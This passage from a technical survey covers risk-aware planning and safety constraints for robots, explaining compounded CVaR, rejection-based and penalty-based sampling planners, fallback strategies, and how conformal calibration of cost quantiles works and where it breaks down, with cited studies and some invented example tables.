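where $R_k$ is the cost of step k and ρ is the CVaR of everything inside its brackets, judged from one step earlier. The purpose is time consistency. Without it, a planner can accept a path and then reject it one step later, even though the robot is in a state that the planner had foreseen.

The corridor and staircase example from the discussion of safety critics shows how this happens. At the start, the chance of a cost of 100 is 4%, so the CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes is 80. The limit is 90, so the planner accepts the path. On half of all trips the robot then reaches the staircase, where the chance of that cost is 8%. The CVaR there is 100, so the planner rejects the path it had accepted. Compounding the CVaR gives 100 at the start, so the planner never sends the robot to the staircase.

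This consistency makes the planner more cautious. For independent, normally distributed costs, Fan and colleagues prove that the compounded risk equals the sum of the per-step CVaRs. In the ten-step example, the compounded risk at the 95% level is 40.6, while the CVaR of the total cost is 26.5. The CVaR of the total would also be 40.6 if the ten costs were perfectly correlated.

STEP estimates the cost of each patch of ground from several hazards, including collisions, high steps, tipping over and slipping. A long-range planner searches for a path with low compounded risk, and a short-range planner turns that path into motions the robot can carry out. The only hard limit on CVaR applies to each position separately. STEP minimises the compounded risk but sets no hard limit on it, so a path over many moderately risky patches can still be acceptable.

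With STEP, a legged robot covered 420 metres of a lava tube in 24 minutes, and a wheeled robot explored two levels of an abandoned subway. Neither test included another planner on the same route, but the researchers report that their earlier planner, which ignored uncertainty, kept changing its plan as sensor noise made obstacles appear and disappear.

### Rejecting a candidate when too many simulations fail

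The simplest way to apply a quantile to a whole trajectory is to count failed simulations. In *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019) simulate each action sequence several times with an ensemble of five models, using the same model throughout each simulation. They discard the sequence if more than a fraction 1−β of the simulations violate a constraint at any step. If the safety cost is the number of violations and the limit is zero, this is equivalent to discarding sequences whose β-quantile of cost exceeds the limit.

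With few simulations, a sequence that fails too often can pass by chance. Suppose β is 0.8 and the planner runs 20 simulations per sequence, so it allows four failures. A sequence with a true failure probability of 30% passes 24% of the time, even if the models are perfect. Out of 500 such sequences, about 120 would pass. With 100 simulations each, only about 2% would.

SAVED also discards a sequence if any simulation ends too far from the states of earlier successful runs. A plan may pass through unfamiliar states, but it has to end near one from which the robot has completed the task before. This partly protects against hazards beyond the planning horizon, which a test on the simulated steps can't detect.

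SAVED sped up a surgical knot-tying motion on a real robot. One arm had to stay within a centimetre of the demonstrated paths, with β = 0.8. More than 75% of attempts succeeded during the first 50 training runs, with occasional violations of this limit. After training, the robot tied the knot in all 20 trials, in about 22 steps on average, compared with 34 in the demonstrations. In simulated navigation tasks, the robot never hit an obstacle during training with β = 1, but lower values led to many more collisions.

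Rejection works less well over long horizons. In a task where the surgical robot traced a figure eight, another planner used the same rejection rule but had to plan 30 steps ahead, because it had no estimate of what would happen beyond its horizon. It violated the constraint on nearly every run. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect it hardly ever sampled a sequence that passed. If each random action has a 70% chance of keeping the arm within bounds, about 14 of 500 ten-step sequences stay within bounds throughout. For 500 30-step sequences, the expected number is 0.01.

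### The robust cross-entropy method

Liu and colleagues combine rejection with a search that improves in rounds. Their robust cross-entropy method works as follows:

1. Draw 500 sequences of eight actions from a normal distribution.
2. Simulate each sequence with every ensemble member. Average the reward over the members. For the safety cost, take the highest prediction of any member at each step, then add up the steps.
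3. Keep the sequences that satisfy the constraint and, among these, the 12 with the highest reward. If none satisfies it, keep the 12 with the lowest cost.
4. Fit a new normal distribution to the kept sequences and repeat, for up to eight rounds. Return the kept sequence with the highest reward.

The cost estimate for a sequence is

$$\hat C=\sum_{t}\beta^t\max_{b}c(s^b_{t+1}),$$

where $s^b_{t+1}$ is the state that member b predicts, c is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and β is a discount factor, unrelated to the β in SAVED. Taking the maximum at each step can combine the worst moments of different members. If four members each predict one violation, but at four different steps, the undiscounted estimate is 4, although no member predicts more than one. With a limit of zero this makes no difference, because a sequence passes only if no member predicts any violation.

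The ensemble had four members for a simulated point robot and five for a car. The 1/(M+1) rule for ensembles implies that four members can all wrongly predict that a trajectory is safe up to one time in five, so taking the maximum of their predicted costs is a weaker safeguard than the term "worst case" suggests.

The researchers compared the method with two planners that subtract a large penalty from the reward for each predicted violation. One searched with the ordinary cross-entropy method, and the other used random shooting, picking the best of 5,000 random sequences. The robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and the level 2 tasks had more obstacles. The table shows the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs.

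| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with penalty | Random shooting with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust method had by far the fewest violations on every task, but slightly lower reward. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but not for the worst-case estimate in particular. The two methods it was compared with used the same ensemble, cost model and trajectory sampling, so the gap mainly reflects the switch from a penalty to a feasibility test. Isolating the effect of the worst-case estimate would require a version that keeps the feasibility test but averages the ensemble members' costs.

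Liu and colleagues explain why the feasibility test helps near a hazard. If only five of the 500 sequences are safe, the robust method fits the next distribution to those five. The penalty version still keeps 12 sequences, so at least seven of them are unsafe and shift the next batch towards the hazard.

The feasibility test works poorly when very few sequences pass. If only one passes, the fitted distribution has no spread and the search stops there. With 500 candidates, that sequence may well have passed only because the models underestimated its cost. Setting a minimum spread keeps the search going. Testing the sequence again with fresh simulations would show whether it passed by chance, but would not reveal an error that all the models share.

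### Penalties, weights and ranking

A penalty lowers the scores of risky trajectories without excluding them, as in the driving planner of Qu and colleagues. The planner can therefore still choose a risky trajectory if its reward is high enough, and the result also depends on what the penalty measures.

*Learning from World Feedback* tested several penalties in a simulated arena with fixed and moving obstacles, running 200 episodes per setting with the same planner and dynamics model throughout. Without a penalty, 26% of episodes ended in a collision. The rate rose to 34% with a strong penalty on ensemble disagreement about the next state and fell to 14% with an equally strong penalty on the output of a learned collision predictor. The increase to 34% could be chance, but the disagreement penalty clearly didn't help.

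According to the paper, this happens because disagreement is high where motion is hard to predict, while collisions happen at the edges of obstacles. The correlation between disagreement and collisions was only about 0.1. A planner that avoids disagreement steers toward predictable places, including some close to obstacles. A quantile test therefore has to use the ensemble's spread in predicted safety cost, and adding a margin for disagreement about the state can't replace it.

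*BC-MPPI* (Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weight of each candidate instead. It builds on model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a sampling planner that returns a weighted average of its candidates. MPPI gives a candidate with running cost J a weight proportional to $e^{-J/\lambda}$, where λ controls how strongly the average favours low-cost candidates. BC-MPPI multiplies this weight by p, the predicted probability that the candidate satisfies all the constraints.

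The researchers present this as an alternative to penalties, but

$$p\,e^{-J/\lambda}=e^{-(J-\lambda\ln p)/\lambda},$$

so it has the same effect as adding a penalty of −λ ln p to the running cost. A candidate with a 99% chance of violating a constraint receives a penalty of only 4.6λ, and a tempting enough shortcut can make up for that.

In simulations of a quadrotor with up to 15 obstacles, BC-MPPI reached the target in every scenario, while MPPI with a fixed penalty never did. It also had fewer collisions in the hardest scenarios than a version of MPPI that rejects unsafe samples, although it ran more slowly. It is hard to credit the predicted probabilities for these results, because the network that produced them explained only 8% of the variance in held-out data. The network may have predicted poorly because its inputs were the quadrotor's state and the planned controls, without the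 positions of the obstacles.

Averaging candidate trajectories can also produce an unsafe plan. If half the candidates pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may run into it. A planner that averages should therefore test the final plan as well. The robust cross-entropy method avoids the problem by returning one of the sequences it has tested.

A planner can also rank candidates by their cost quantile alone. This is usually a poor choice when some candidates pass the test, because the safest plan is often to stay put. It makes more sense when every candidate fails.

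### When no candidate passes

A safe plan may still exist even if the planner rejects every sample. If one random sequence in a thousand is safe, 500 samples will include no safe sequence 61% of the time. As *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* points out, no finite number of samples guarantees that rejection will leave a feasible trajectory.

The planner in that paper uses the gradients of the learned models to move a plan towards the safe region. It starts from its previous plan or from one that a small MPPI search computes from about 3,000 sampled sequences, whichever scores better. Starting this way, it had fewer violations than planners that drew 128 times as many samples, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. It was much less safe without the sampled start. The planner reports when it has found no feasible plan, but it may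 miss one that exists because it searches only near its starting point.

An improvement that needs less computation is to add a few hand-picked candidates to the random ones. STEP's short-range planner starts from a library that includes its previous plan and a braking manoeuvre. If a quantile planner always includes braking among its candidates, then when no candidate passes the test, even braking has failed it.

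When the search still finds nothing, Liu and colleagues use the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. Because they use a discount factor of 0.4, a violation at the first step counts as 1, while violations at all seven later steps add up to only 0.67. The planner therefore ranks a plan that violates the constraint at all seven later steps above one that violates it only at the first. That is reasonable if replanning will avoid the later violations in time, but dangerous otherwise.

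STEP picks the lowest-cost trajectory in its library that avoids a collision, and if every trajectory collides, the robot brakes as hard as it can. When the robot is trapped, STEP can also lower its caution level gradually until a plan passes. This finds the least risky escape, but if the lowering is automatic, there is no longer a fixed standard, since almost any plan will pass at a low enough level. A designer who allows automatic lowering should set a minimum level and record every use.

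Stopping is the most common fallback. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested a planner with a safety filter. When the filter rejects an action, the robot brakes for five simulator steps and plans again. They separately count episodes that reach the goal, end in a contact, or do neither within 60 actions. Collision counts alone would not show whether a robot avoided contact by braking continuously and never reaching the goal.

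Stopping isn't always safe, though. In the tests by Roldan Sanchez and colleagues, the fast robot no longer had enough room to stop by the time the planner needed a fallback. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that loses its vision system and lands at once, possibly on a road or in a tree.

Their controller therefore prepares the fallback in advance. The designer defines recovery sets, which are sets of states where the robot can remain safe without the unreliable component, such as standing still on the ground in an open field. At every step the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that ends in a recovery set, and adjusts the normal plan as little as possible to keep the fallback available. The guarantee assumes that disturbances such as wind stay within known limits.

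A quantile planner could use the same idea by accepting a candidate only if the robot can still reach a safe stop after the first action. If the next search finds no acceptable candidate, the robot makes the stop the planner has already checked.

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2025) presents SODA-MPC, a system that switches to a fallback when its predictions look unreliable, without waiting for the search to fail. It drives a simulated car towards a pedestrian crossing. An ensemble predicts the pedestrian's path, and the car normally avoids the average prediction. When the spread of the predictions exceeds a threshold set on held-out data, the car instead avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

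Each method was tested in 20 simulations. In some, the pedestrian crossed normally, and in others, the pedestrian ran at the car after 1.3 seconds to force a collision.

| Method | Got past a normal pedestrian | Collided with a pedestrian who ran at the car |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction only | 70% | Yes |
| Average prediction with a calibrated margin | 60% | Yes |
| SODA-MPC | 60% | No |
| Fallback only | 0% | No |

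The calibrated margin failed because it came from data on ordinary pedestrians. The fallback controller alone was safe but made no useful progress, and switching between the two controllers kept most of the performance. The evidence on safety is weak, since even 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

As with the constraints, the trigger's error rate per prediction grows over a whole trajectory. With a larger prediction model and real traffic data, Contreras and colleagues set the threshold so that about 4% of ordinary predictions would raise a false alarm. Because a single alarm was enough to flag a whole trajectory, the monitor flagged 13.9% of 6,230 normal ones. It also missed 8.3% of the trajectories in which a pedestrian behaved abnormally. In those cases, the ensemble members' predictions were too similar to trigger the fallback, so the car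 would have kept using the average prediction.

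## Checking and correcting the quantile with held-out data

A planner can apply the quantile test correctly and still accept unsafe trajectories, because the predicted quantile may be too low. An engineer can check this by comparing predictions with the real costs of held-out trajectories, which played no part in training. The engineer can also use this kind of data to correct the quantile, with a mathematical guarantee. But the guarantee requires future trajectories to resemble the held-out ones, and the trajectories a planner chooses tend to differ from them.

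### Counting exceedances

To test a 95% quantile, an engineer predicts it for 200 held-out trajectories, runs each one to the end on the robot or in an accurate simulator, and counts how many have a cost above the prediction. If the quantile is correct, about 10 will. The count would then fall between 4 and 16 about 97% of the time, so 14 is consistent with a correct quantile, but 20 suggests that the predictions are too low.

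Checking a higher quantile takes more held-out data. Even if no trajectory's cost exceeds its predicted quantile, it takes 299 trajectories to show with 95% confidence that a 99% quantile is high enough. These must come from separate trips, because ten overlapping stretches of one trip largely share the same error and provide little more evidence than one.

The overall count can hide a dangerous pattern, as in this invented test:

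| Trajectories | Number | Exceedances | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 900 | 20 | 97.8% |
| Through a doorway | 100 | 30 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

Overall coverage is exactly right, but nearly one doorway trip in three has a cost above the predicted quantile. The engineer should therefore repeat the count for each region. Model errors build up over a simulated trajectory, so it also helps to count by horizon, comparing the cost after one, five and ten steps with the quantile predicted for that point. If someone checks 20 groups, one or two may look bad by chance, and fresh data for those groups will usually show whether the problem is real.

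Coverage matters most for the trajectories that the planner chooses. Because of the optimizer's curse, coverage can be 95% for random candidates and much lower for the chosen ones. A controller that replans at every step never finishes a plan, so the full plan's actual cost is not observed. Measuring coverage for chosen plans therefore requires separate test runs in which the robot follows each plan to the end, in a simulator or somewhere a collision does no harm.

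### Conformalised quantile regression

The version of conformal calibration for learned quantiles is conformalised quantile regression. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, use it with a lower and an upper quantile. A cost limit needs only the upper one:

1. Split the recorded trajectories into a training set and a calibration set of n trajectories.
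2. Train a network on the training set with the check loss, so that it predicts the (1−α)-quantile $\hat q(\tau)$ of a trajectory's cost.
3. For each calibration trajectory, compute the error $e_i=C_i-\hat q(\tau_i)$, the true cost minus the predicted quantile. A positive error means that the prediction was too low.
4. Sort the errors and take the one with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it s.
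5. Add s to every future prediction, and accept a trajectory only if $\hat q(\tau)+s\le d$.

With 99 calibration trajectories and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 4, a predicted quantile of 20 becomes 24 and passes a limit of 25, while a prediction of 22 becomes 26 and fails. The correction s can also be negative. If the network's predicted quantiles are too high and s is −3, a prediction of 27 becomes 24 and passes.

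The guarantee holds because the error of a new trajectory, drawn the same way as the 99 calibration trajectories, is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. The chance that it is at or below the 95th smallest calibration error is therefore at least 95%, and in that case the trajectory's cost is at or below the corrected quantile. This argument works for any cost distribution and any network, though a poor network leads to a larger correction.

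A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration trajectories. With only 18, the correction would have to be the 19th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so no finite correction guarantees 95%. A 95% level also requires 19 ensemble members, but the calibration errors are measured against real outcomes, so they reflect any error that all the models share.

The 95% is also an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 trajectories, about one set in twenty gives a true coverage below 91%. With 1,000, that threshold rises to about 94%.

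### Exchangeability and the doorway problem

The rank argument requires the calibration trajectories and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent trips with the same robot, building and controller satisfy this requirement. Trips are not exchangeable if the floor was dry during calibration and is wet now. Successive steps of one trip aren't exchangeable either if errors tend to grow during the trip.

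Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee applies only to average coverage across all situations. In the doorway example, average coverage is already 95%, so the correction is close to zero and doorway coverage stays at 70%. The engineer can calibrate doorways separately, using the 96th smallest error from 100 doorway trajectories. Each group needs at least 19 trajectories, so this works for a few groups but not for every combination of place, speed and lighting.

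Another option is to vary the size of the correction. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) present SLS², a controller that plans from camera images with a latent world model. They train an extra network to predict how large the world model's error will be in each situation and in which directions, then calibrate the ratio of actual to predicted error. The resulting bounds are wide where the network predicts large errors. But if it wrongly predicts small errors in doorways, coverage there stays low.

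### One guarantee for a whole plan

A total cost is a single number, so the five-step procedure above already covers a whole trajectory. A controller that instead bounds the robot's predicted position has to cover many time steps at once. Nath and colleagues do this with the union bound, dividing the allowed chance of failure equally among the time steps. For a ten-step plan with a 5% chance of failure, each step gets 0.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration transitions.

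*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel et al., 2026) calculates one score per trajectory. For every coordinate at each step, it divides the prediction error by the largest error seen at that step in training, and the highest ratio is the score. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and α = 0.05, the 951st smallest score sets the width of the bounds at all steps. A new trajectory then stays within all the bounds with 95% probability, however its errors at different steps are correlated. This avoids the extra width that a union bound would add, but each complete trajectory contributes only one score.

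### Calibrating on unsafe cases alone

A designer may care more about the miss rate, the share of unsafe trajectories that the test accepts, than about overall coverage. Calibrating only on unsafe cases bounds the miss rate.

Suppose an engineer has 49 held-out trajectories whose true cost was over the limit. The planner accepts a new trajectory only if its predicted quantile is below the lowest prediction for any of those 49. A new unsafe trajectory is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the ranking, so it has the lowest prediction, and passes, at most one time in 50. In general, a miss rate of δ requires at least

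$$m\ge\frac{1}{\delta}-1$$

unsafe cases, which is 49 for 2% and 999 for 0.1%. If the lowest of the 49 predictions is 17, the planner has to reject everything at 17 or above, although the cost limit is 25.

Nath and colleagues apply this idea to a classifier that gives each latent state a score, which is positive if the state is safe. They raise the threshold until only the chosen share of held-out violating images still scores above it. To get these images without any failures, they sample robot positions in a simulator, label them using the known constraint and render them as images. Without a simulator, they would need 999 recorded violations for a miss rate of 0.1%.

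Even with a low miss rate, most accepted trajectories can be unsafe. If 990 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, a 2% miss rate lets through about 20 of them, compared with at most 10 safe ones. The bound also depends on which unsafe cases are in the calibration set. Pictures of a gripper far above its height limit are easy to classify, but a planner searching for the quickest permitted route will often come close to the limit, where the classifier makes more mistakes.

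### Trillions of kilometres

Even a failure probability of 0.1% is far too high for driving. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) calculate that a car with a 0.1% chance of a violation in each ten-second plan would have a violation about every three hours. They put the probability for human drivers below one in ten million, and argue that autonomous cars need about one in a hundred million, or δ = 10⁻⁸. They found no explicit guarantee below 0.1% in the work they surveyed.

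They estimated how much data was needed from drone recordings of German motorways. For each test trajectory, they looked for training trajectories that stayed within two feet of it for the first two seconds and had similar traffic around them. They fitted bounds to these training trajectories and counted how often the test drivers went outside them. Their assumptions favoured the models. Every test situation had close matches in the training data, the models were given each driver's target lane, and the bounds had to hold for only two seconds before the car planned again.

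Even so, bounds from a normal distribution were reasonable only down to a δ of about 1%, and mixtures of up to four normal distributions did no better at low δ. Quantile bounds were much more accurate than normal ones for δ above 10%, but quickly got worse below that. The smallest δ at which they stayed accurate was roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data. If this trend continues, accurate bounds at a δ of 10⁻⁸ would require data from trillions of kilometres of driving. All cars and trucks in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018.

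The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so the exact figure means little. But the trend makes sense, because a one-in-a-hundred-million event appears on average once in a hundred million trajectories. Conformal calibration also needs a hundred million trajectories under the 1/δ − 1 rule. At ten seconds each and 100 km/h, that is about 28 million kilometres, far less than trillions. But that much data gives only a finite bound that holds on average over all situations, not an accurate bound for each.

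Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining independent components, such as a camera and a radar that rarely fail together. Cheng and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for predicting people. If a driver swerves without warning, two prediction models will probably both be wrong.

### Why planning breaks the guarantee

Suppose an engineer calibrates the quantile on trips with a human operator and then hands control to the planner. The planner cuts corners that the operator didn't cut and speeds up wherever the models predict a low cost. It reaches states and picks actions that don't appear in the calibration data, where the errors can be any size and the rank argument no longer applies.

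Selecting a plan from many candidates causes problems even in familiar environments. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their 95% guarantee applies to a trajectory like those in the calibration data, not to all the candidates the planner examines. Extending the guarantee to the chosen plan requires also assuming that this plan is exchangeable with the calibration data, which consist of actions recorded from experts and controllers.

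For a fixed list of 500 candidates, each of which resembles the calibration data, a designer could require all 500 quantiles to hold at once. Dividing 5% by 500 leaves 0.01% per candidate, which calls for at least 9,999 calibration trajectories. This doesn't work for a search that proceeds in rounds, because later candidates depend on the predictions for earlier ones.

Calibrating on the planner's own choices is more practical. The engineer runs the finished planner in 99 test situations, has the robot follow each chosen plan to the end in a simulator, and computes the correction from those errors. The correction must not influence the search, since a planner that added it to every candidate's cost would choose different plans with different errors. Instead, the planner searches without the correction, then applies it to the chosen plan as a final check. If the corrected quantile is over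 the limit, the robot uses its fallback. In situations like the test ones, the chance that a plan passes this check and still has an actual cost over the limit is at most 5%. Strictly, this holds only for the first search of a trip, because the fallback can take the robot into situations that the tests didn't include.

### Adjusting the level during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction doesn't assume that new data resemble old data. After each outcome it adjusts the level:

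$$\alpha_{k+1}=\alpha_k+\eta(\alpha-e_k).$$

Here α is the target miss rate, η is a step size, and $e_k$ is 1 if the outcome exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. With α and η both 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_k$ by 0.0475, which makes the next bound more cautious, and a success raises it by 0.0025. Nineteen successes undo one miss, so in the long run about one outcome in 20 is a miss.

If $\alpha_k$ starts at α, the share of misses over K steps differs from α by at most

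$$\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\eta}{K\eta},$$

whatever the data look like. In this example the difference is at most 20/K, which is 2 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 20 points after 100. The guarantee puts no limit on when the misses happen. A robot could predict correctly for 95 steps in open space and be wrong for the five steps next to an obstacle. The method also sometimes sets an infinite bound, and then no candidate passes. Feedback is slow as well, because the error of a ten-step prediction becomes known only ten steps later.

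Three related studies combine this method with a control barrier function, a function h that is positive in safe states. The barrier condition stops h from falling too quickly, so the robot can approach an obstacle only gradually. The controllers add the adaptive error bound S:

$$h(\hat x_{k+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)+S,$$

where $\hat x_{k+1}$ is the predicted next state and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the current margin the robot may use up in one step.

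Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025) tested this in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* on a simulated mobile robot and a pendulum, whose dynamics the controller learned as it ran. They ran ten learning processes of 50 episodes with each of three types of model. The lowest value of h was positive on average for every model on both systems, though sometimes only about 0.01.

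*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a later study with more runs. The team set a target miss rate of 2% and repeated the whole learning process 100 times on each of two simulated systems. A cart balancing a pole stayed safe throughout training in every run, and a quadrotor did so in 98% of runs. Without the margin S, the same controller was safe in 19% of the cart runs and none of the quadrotor runs. This is strong evidence that the margin helps, but the 98% does not confirm the 2% target, because the target applies to single predictions and the robot can still be well inside the safe set when a prediction misses its bound.

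The 2026 study that adds conformalised quantile regression compares it with an adaptive bound based on absolute errors. A mobile robot and a quadrotor had to get past an obstacle under random disturbances, with 100 runs per setting. Without any error bound, the mobile robot never succeeded, and the quadrotor succeeded in 40–45% of runs. Both adaptive versions always succeeded. With learned quantiles, the mobile robot wasted less space because it passed closer to the obstacle, with a lowest h of 0.006–0.012, compared with 0.027–0.032 for the absolute-error bound. The disturbance that Zhou and colleagues call time-varying switches at random between the same two distributions at every step, which amounts to one fixed mixture. The tests therefore show that the method copes with unknown noise, but they don't show whether it can follow a lasting change.

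### Weighted calibration outside the training data

A robot sometimes has to cross a region without data. To handle this, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, give more weight to calibration cases close to the planned state and action. A case at distance D gets the weight $\rho^{D}$, with ρ at most 1. The error bound is a weighted quantile of a set containing the calibration errors and one imaginary infinite error with weight 1. At the 95% level, the bound is finite only if the weights of the real cases add up to at least 19. Far from the data, the total may be lower, and the method then gives no finite bound.

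Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the distribution of errors changes gradually, by at most ε per unit of distance. Coverage can then fall short of its target by up to 2ε times the weighted average distance to the calibration cases. If ε is 0.01 and the weighted average distance is 2, a 95% bound might cover only 91%. The sharp edge of an ice patch would violate the assumption, and nobody can measure ε in a region without data.

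Their controller uses these bounds to calculate a tube of states that the robot could reach over the next 15 steps. It plans the path and the steering corrections together so that the whole tube avoids obstacles. In one simulation, a car had to cross a gap between two regions with training data, and it handled differently in the gap. In ten runs, a controller without error margins failed twice, a version with equally wide bounds in every direction failed once, and the full method never failed. Ten runs are too few to rank the three. The difference was larger for a quadcopter that had to pass an obstacle surrounded by an unfamiliar downward pull. The full method succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four for the controller without margins, and one of its two failures was a numerical problem that caused no collision.

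In a related test, the car's prediction errors fell outside the bounds when it first entered unfamiliar territory, which was when accurate bounds mattered most. The errors came back within the bounds only as the calibration set gained new observations, and this took longer when the set already held more old data.

The guarantee also weakens with every new plan. The researchers allow a miss rate of 0.67% per step, so after 100 rounds of replanning, the chance of having stayed safe is only guaranteed to be at least 33%, even if coverage meets its target at every step.

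### People who react to the robot

A pedestrian's path depends partly on what the robot does, so changing the controller changes the data. Suppose an engineer calibrates a position margin with a cautious car that always yields, and pedestrians learn to step out in front of it. If the engineer then widens the margin, the car yields even earlier and pedestrians become bolder, so the errors measured during calibration no longer describe their behaviour.

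One solution is to assume a limit on how strongly people react. Suppose the calibrated margin is 0.6 metres, the new controller changes the car's speed by at most 0.5 m/s, and a change of 1 m/s shifts a pedestrian's position by at most 0.4 metres. The errors can then grow by at most 0.2 metres, so a margin of 0.8 metres keeps the original coverage. The engineer can collect data with the new controller, recalibrate, and make the next small change. The weak point is the 0.4-metre limit, because a few people may react much more strongly.

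Cheng and colleagues suggest relying on rules of interaction rather than on probabilities alone. A rule might be, for example, that a driver who has signalled that they will yield to a merging car does not then speed up to hit it. Such a rule removes some rare events from the calculation, so no one has to estimate their probability, but it protects the robot only if people follow it.

### Calibrated latent world models

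SLS², the controller from *Pixels to Proofs*, uses the same tube method in the latent space of a world model. It calibrates the world model's prediction errors and the safety classifier, and keeps the tube inside a region that contains most of the calibration states. Nath and colleagues tested it on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with about 35 trials per task. The table shows the share of trials without a violation.

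| Constraint | Learned safety filter | Constraints without error margins | SLS² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a joint within a range of angles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the gripper below 9 cm | 0% | 31% | 94% |
| Move a rope around an obstacle | 37% | 69% | 100% |

The middle column is the most informative comparison because that version has the same world model, classifier and region limit, but no margin for prediction errors. The margin made a large difference on two tasks and added little computing time. However, 35 trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 8%. On real robot arms, the researchers tested only the planner without safety constraints.

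Their theorem guarantees that the latent state stays inside the tube with the chosen probability. It assumes errors during control are exchangeable with the calibration errors, and the researchers try to make this realistic by varying the starting states and goals in the calibration runs. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes by the safety classifier, so a state inside the tube can still be unsafe.

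Kim and colleagues convert the latent predictions back into physical positions so that engineers can check constraints directly. Their system, JEPA-Shield, uses overhead images to park a simulated car or a tractor with a trailer. It extends a plan one block of actions at a time, and keeps each extension only if the vehicle could still brake to a stop with its whole position tube clear of obstacles. The researchers compared four versions in 96 trials per setting, and the table shows how often each one parked successfully.

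| Method | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car, photorealistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on predicted lack of clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| Position predictions, no braking check | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Braking check without calibrated margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The full system had no violations in 288 trials, so a true rate above about 1% per trial is unlikely in these settings. The penalty method had violations in 12.5–41.7% of trials. Without the calibrated margin, some violations occurred in the first two settings, so the margin helped, but the braking check accounts for much of the improvement in safety.

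This record is better than the formal guarantee, which allows a 5% failure rate for a single plan carried out without replanning. The guarantee covers only errors in the predicted motion. It assumes that obstacles stand still and that the system reads their positions from the image correctly or errs on the cautious side.

Cao and Bansal's filter sets the size of its uncertainty set by adaptive calibration, becoming more cautious after wrong predictions. They limit the set to a maximum radius, calibrated on whole trajectories, because the filter might otherwise consider latent states that can't occur in reality. This cap weakens the guarantee, since errors larger than the maximum radius fall outside the set however cautious the filter becomes. With their settings for the real robot arm, the theorem gives at least a 75% chance that the share of prediction errors outside the set is at most 45%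 plus 17/T, where T is the number of steps in the run. At 15 steps per second, this limit is 56% for a ten-second run. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter has no formal safety guarantee, and that its recovery actions can break exchangeability if the calibration data contain no such actions. The main evidence for the filter is therefore its performance in the tests, where the real-robot runs replayed recorded trajectories.

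## Choosing the quantile level: safety against performance

Calibration with suitable data can make a 95% quantile cover 95% of similar trajectories, but it doesn't determine whether the planner should use 90%, 95% or 99%. No formula converts the level into the share of trips that end in a violation, because that share also depends on how many plans the robot follows per trip, how many candidates the planner compares and how safe the fallback is. The designer has to measure violations and return at several levels and choose a level based on the results.

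### Set the tolerable rate, then sweep

1. Decide what share of episodes may end in a violation, before looking at any returns.
2. Run the planner at several quantile levels, with the same starting positions and obstacle layouts for each.
3. For each level, record the violations, the return and how often the planner used its fallback. Plot violations and return with confidence intervals.
4. Discard every level where the upper end of the interval for the violation rate is above the tolerable rate.
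5. From the remaining levels, take the one with the highest return.
6. Test that level again in new episodes.

A designer who sees the returns first may be tempted to accept more violations in exchange for higher returns, a trade that a separate safety cost should prevent. The chosen level is retested because the level with the best results in the sweep was probably also a little lucky, since the optimizer's curse affects levels as well as trajectories.

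In these invented results, the tolerable rate is 2% and the planner ran 1,000 episodes at each quantile level. The upper limits hold with 95% confidence.

| Quantile level | Violations | Upper limit on the rate | Average return | Searches that ended in the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61 | 7.5% | 20.8 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 34 | 4.5% | 20.5 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 17 | 2.5% | 19.7 | 2% |
| 98% | 9 | 1.6% | 18.1 | 5% |
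| 99% | 7 | 1.3% | 15.2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 15 | 2.3% | 8.4 | 41% |

At the 95% level, the observed violation rate is 1.7%, but the true rate could be 2.5%, so this level does not qualify. The 98% and 99% levels both qualify, and the 98% level has the higher return. Violations rise again at 99.9% because the planner rarely finds an acceptable plan and falls back on braking, which is sometimes unsafe. Someone who tested only the 95% and 99.9% levels would have seen almost no difference in safety and a much lower return at 99.9%.

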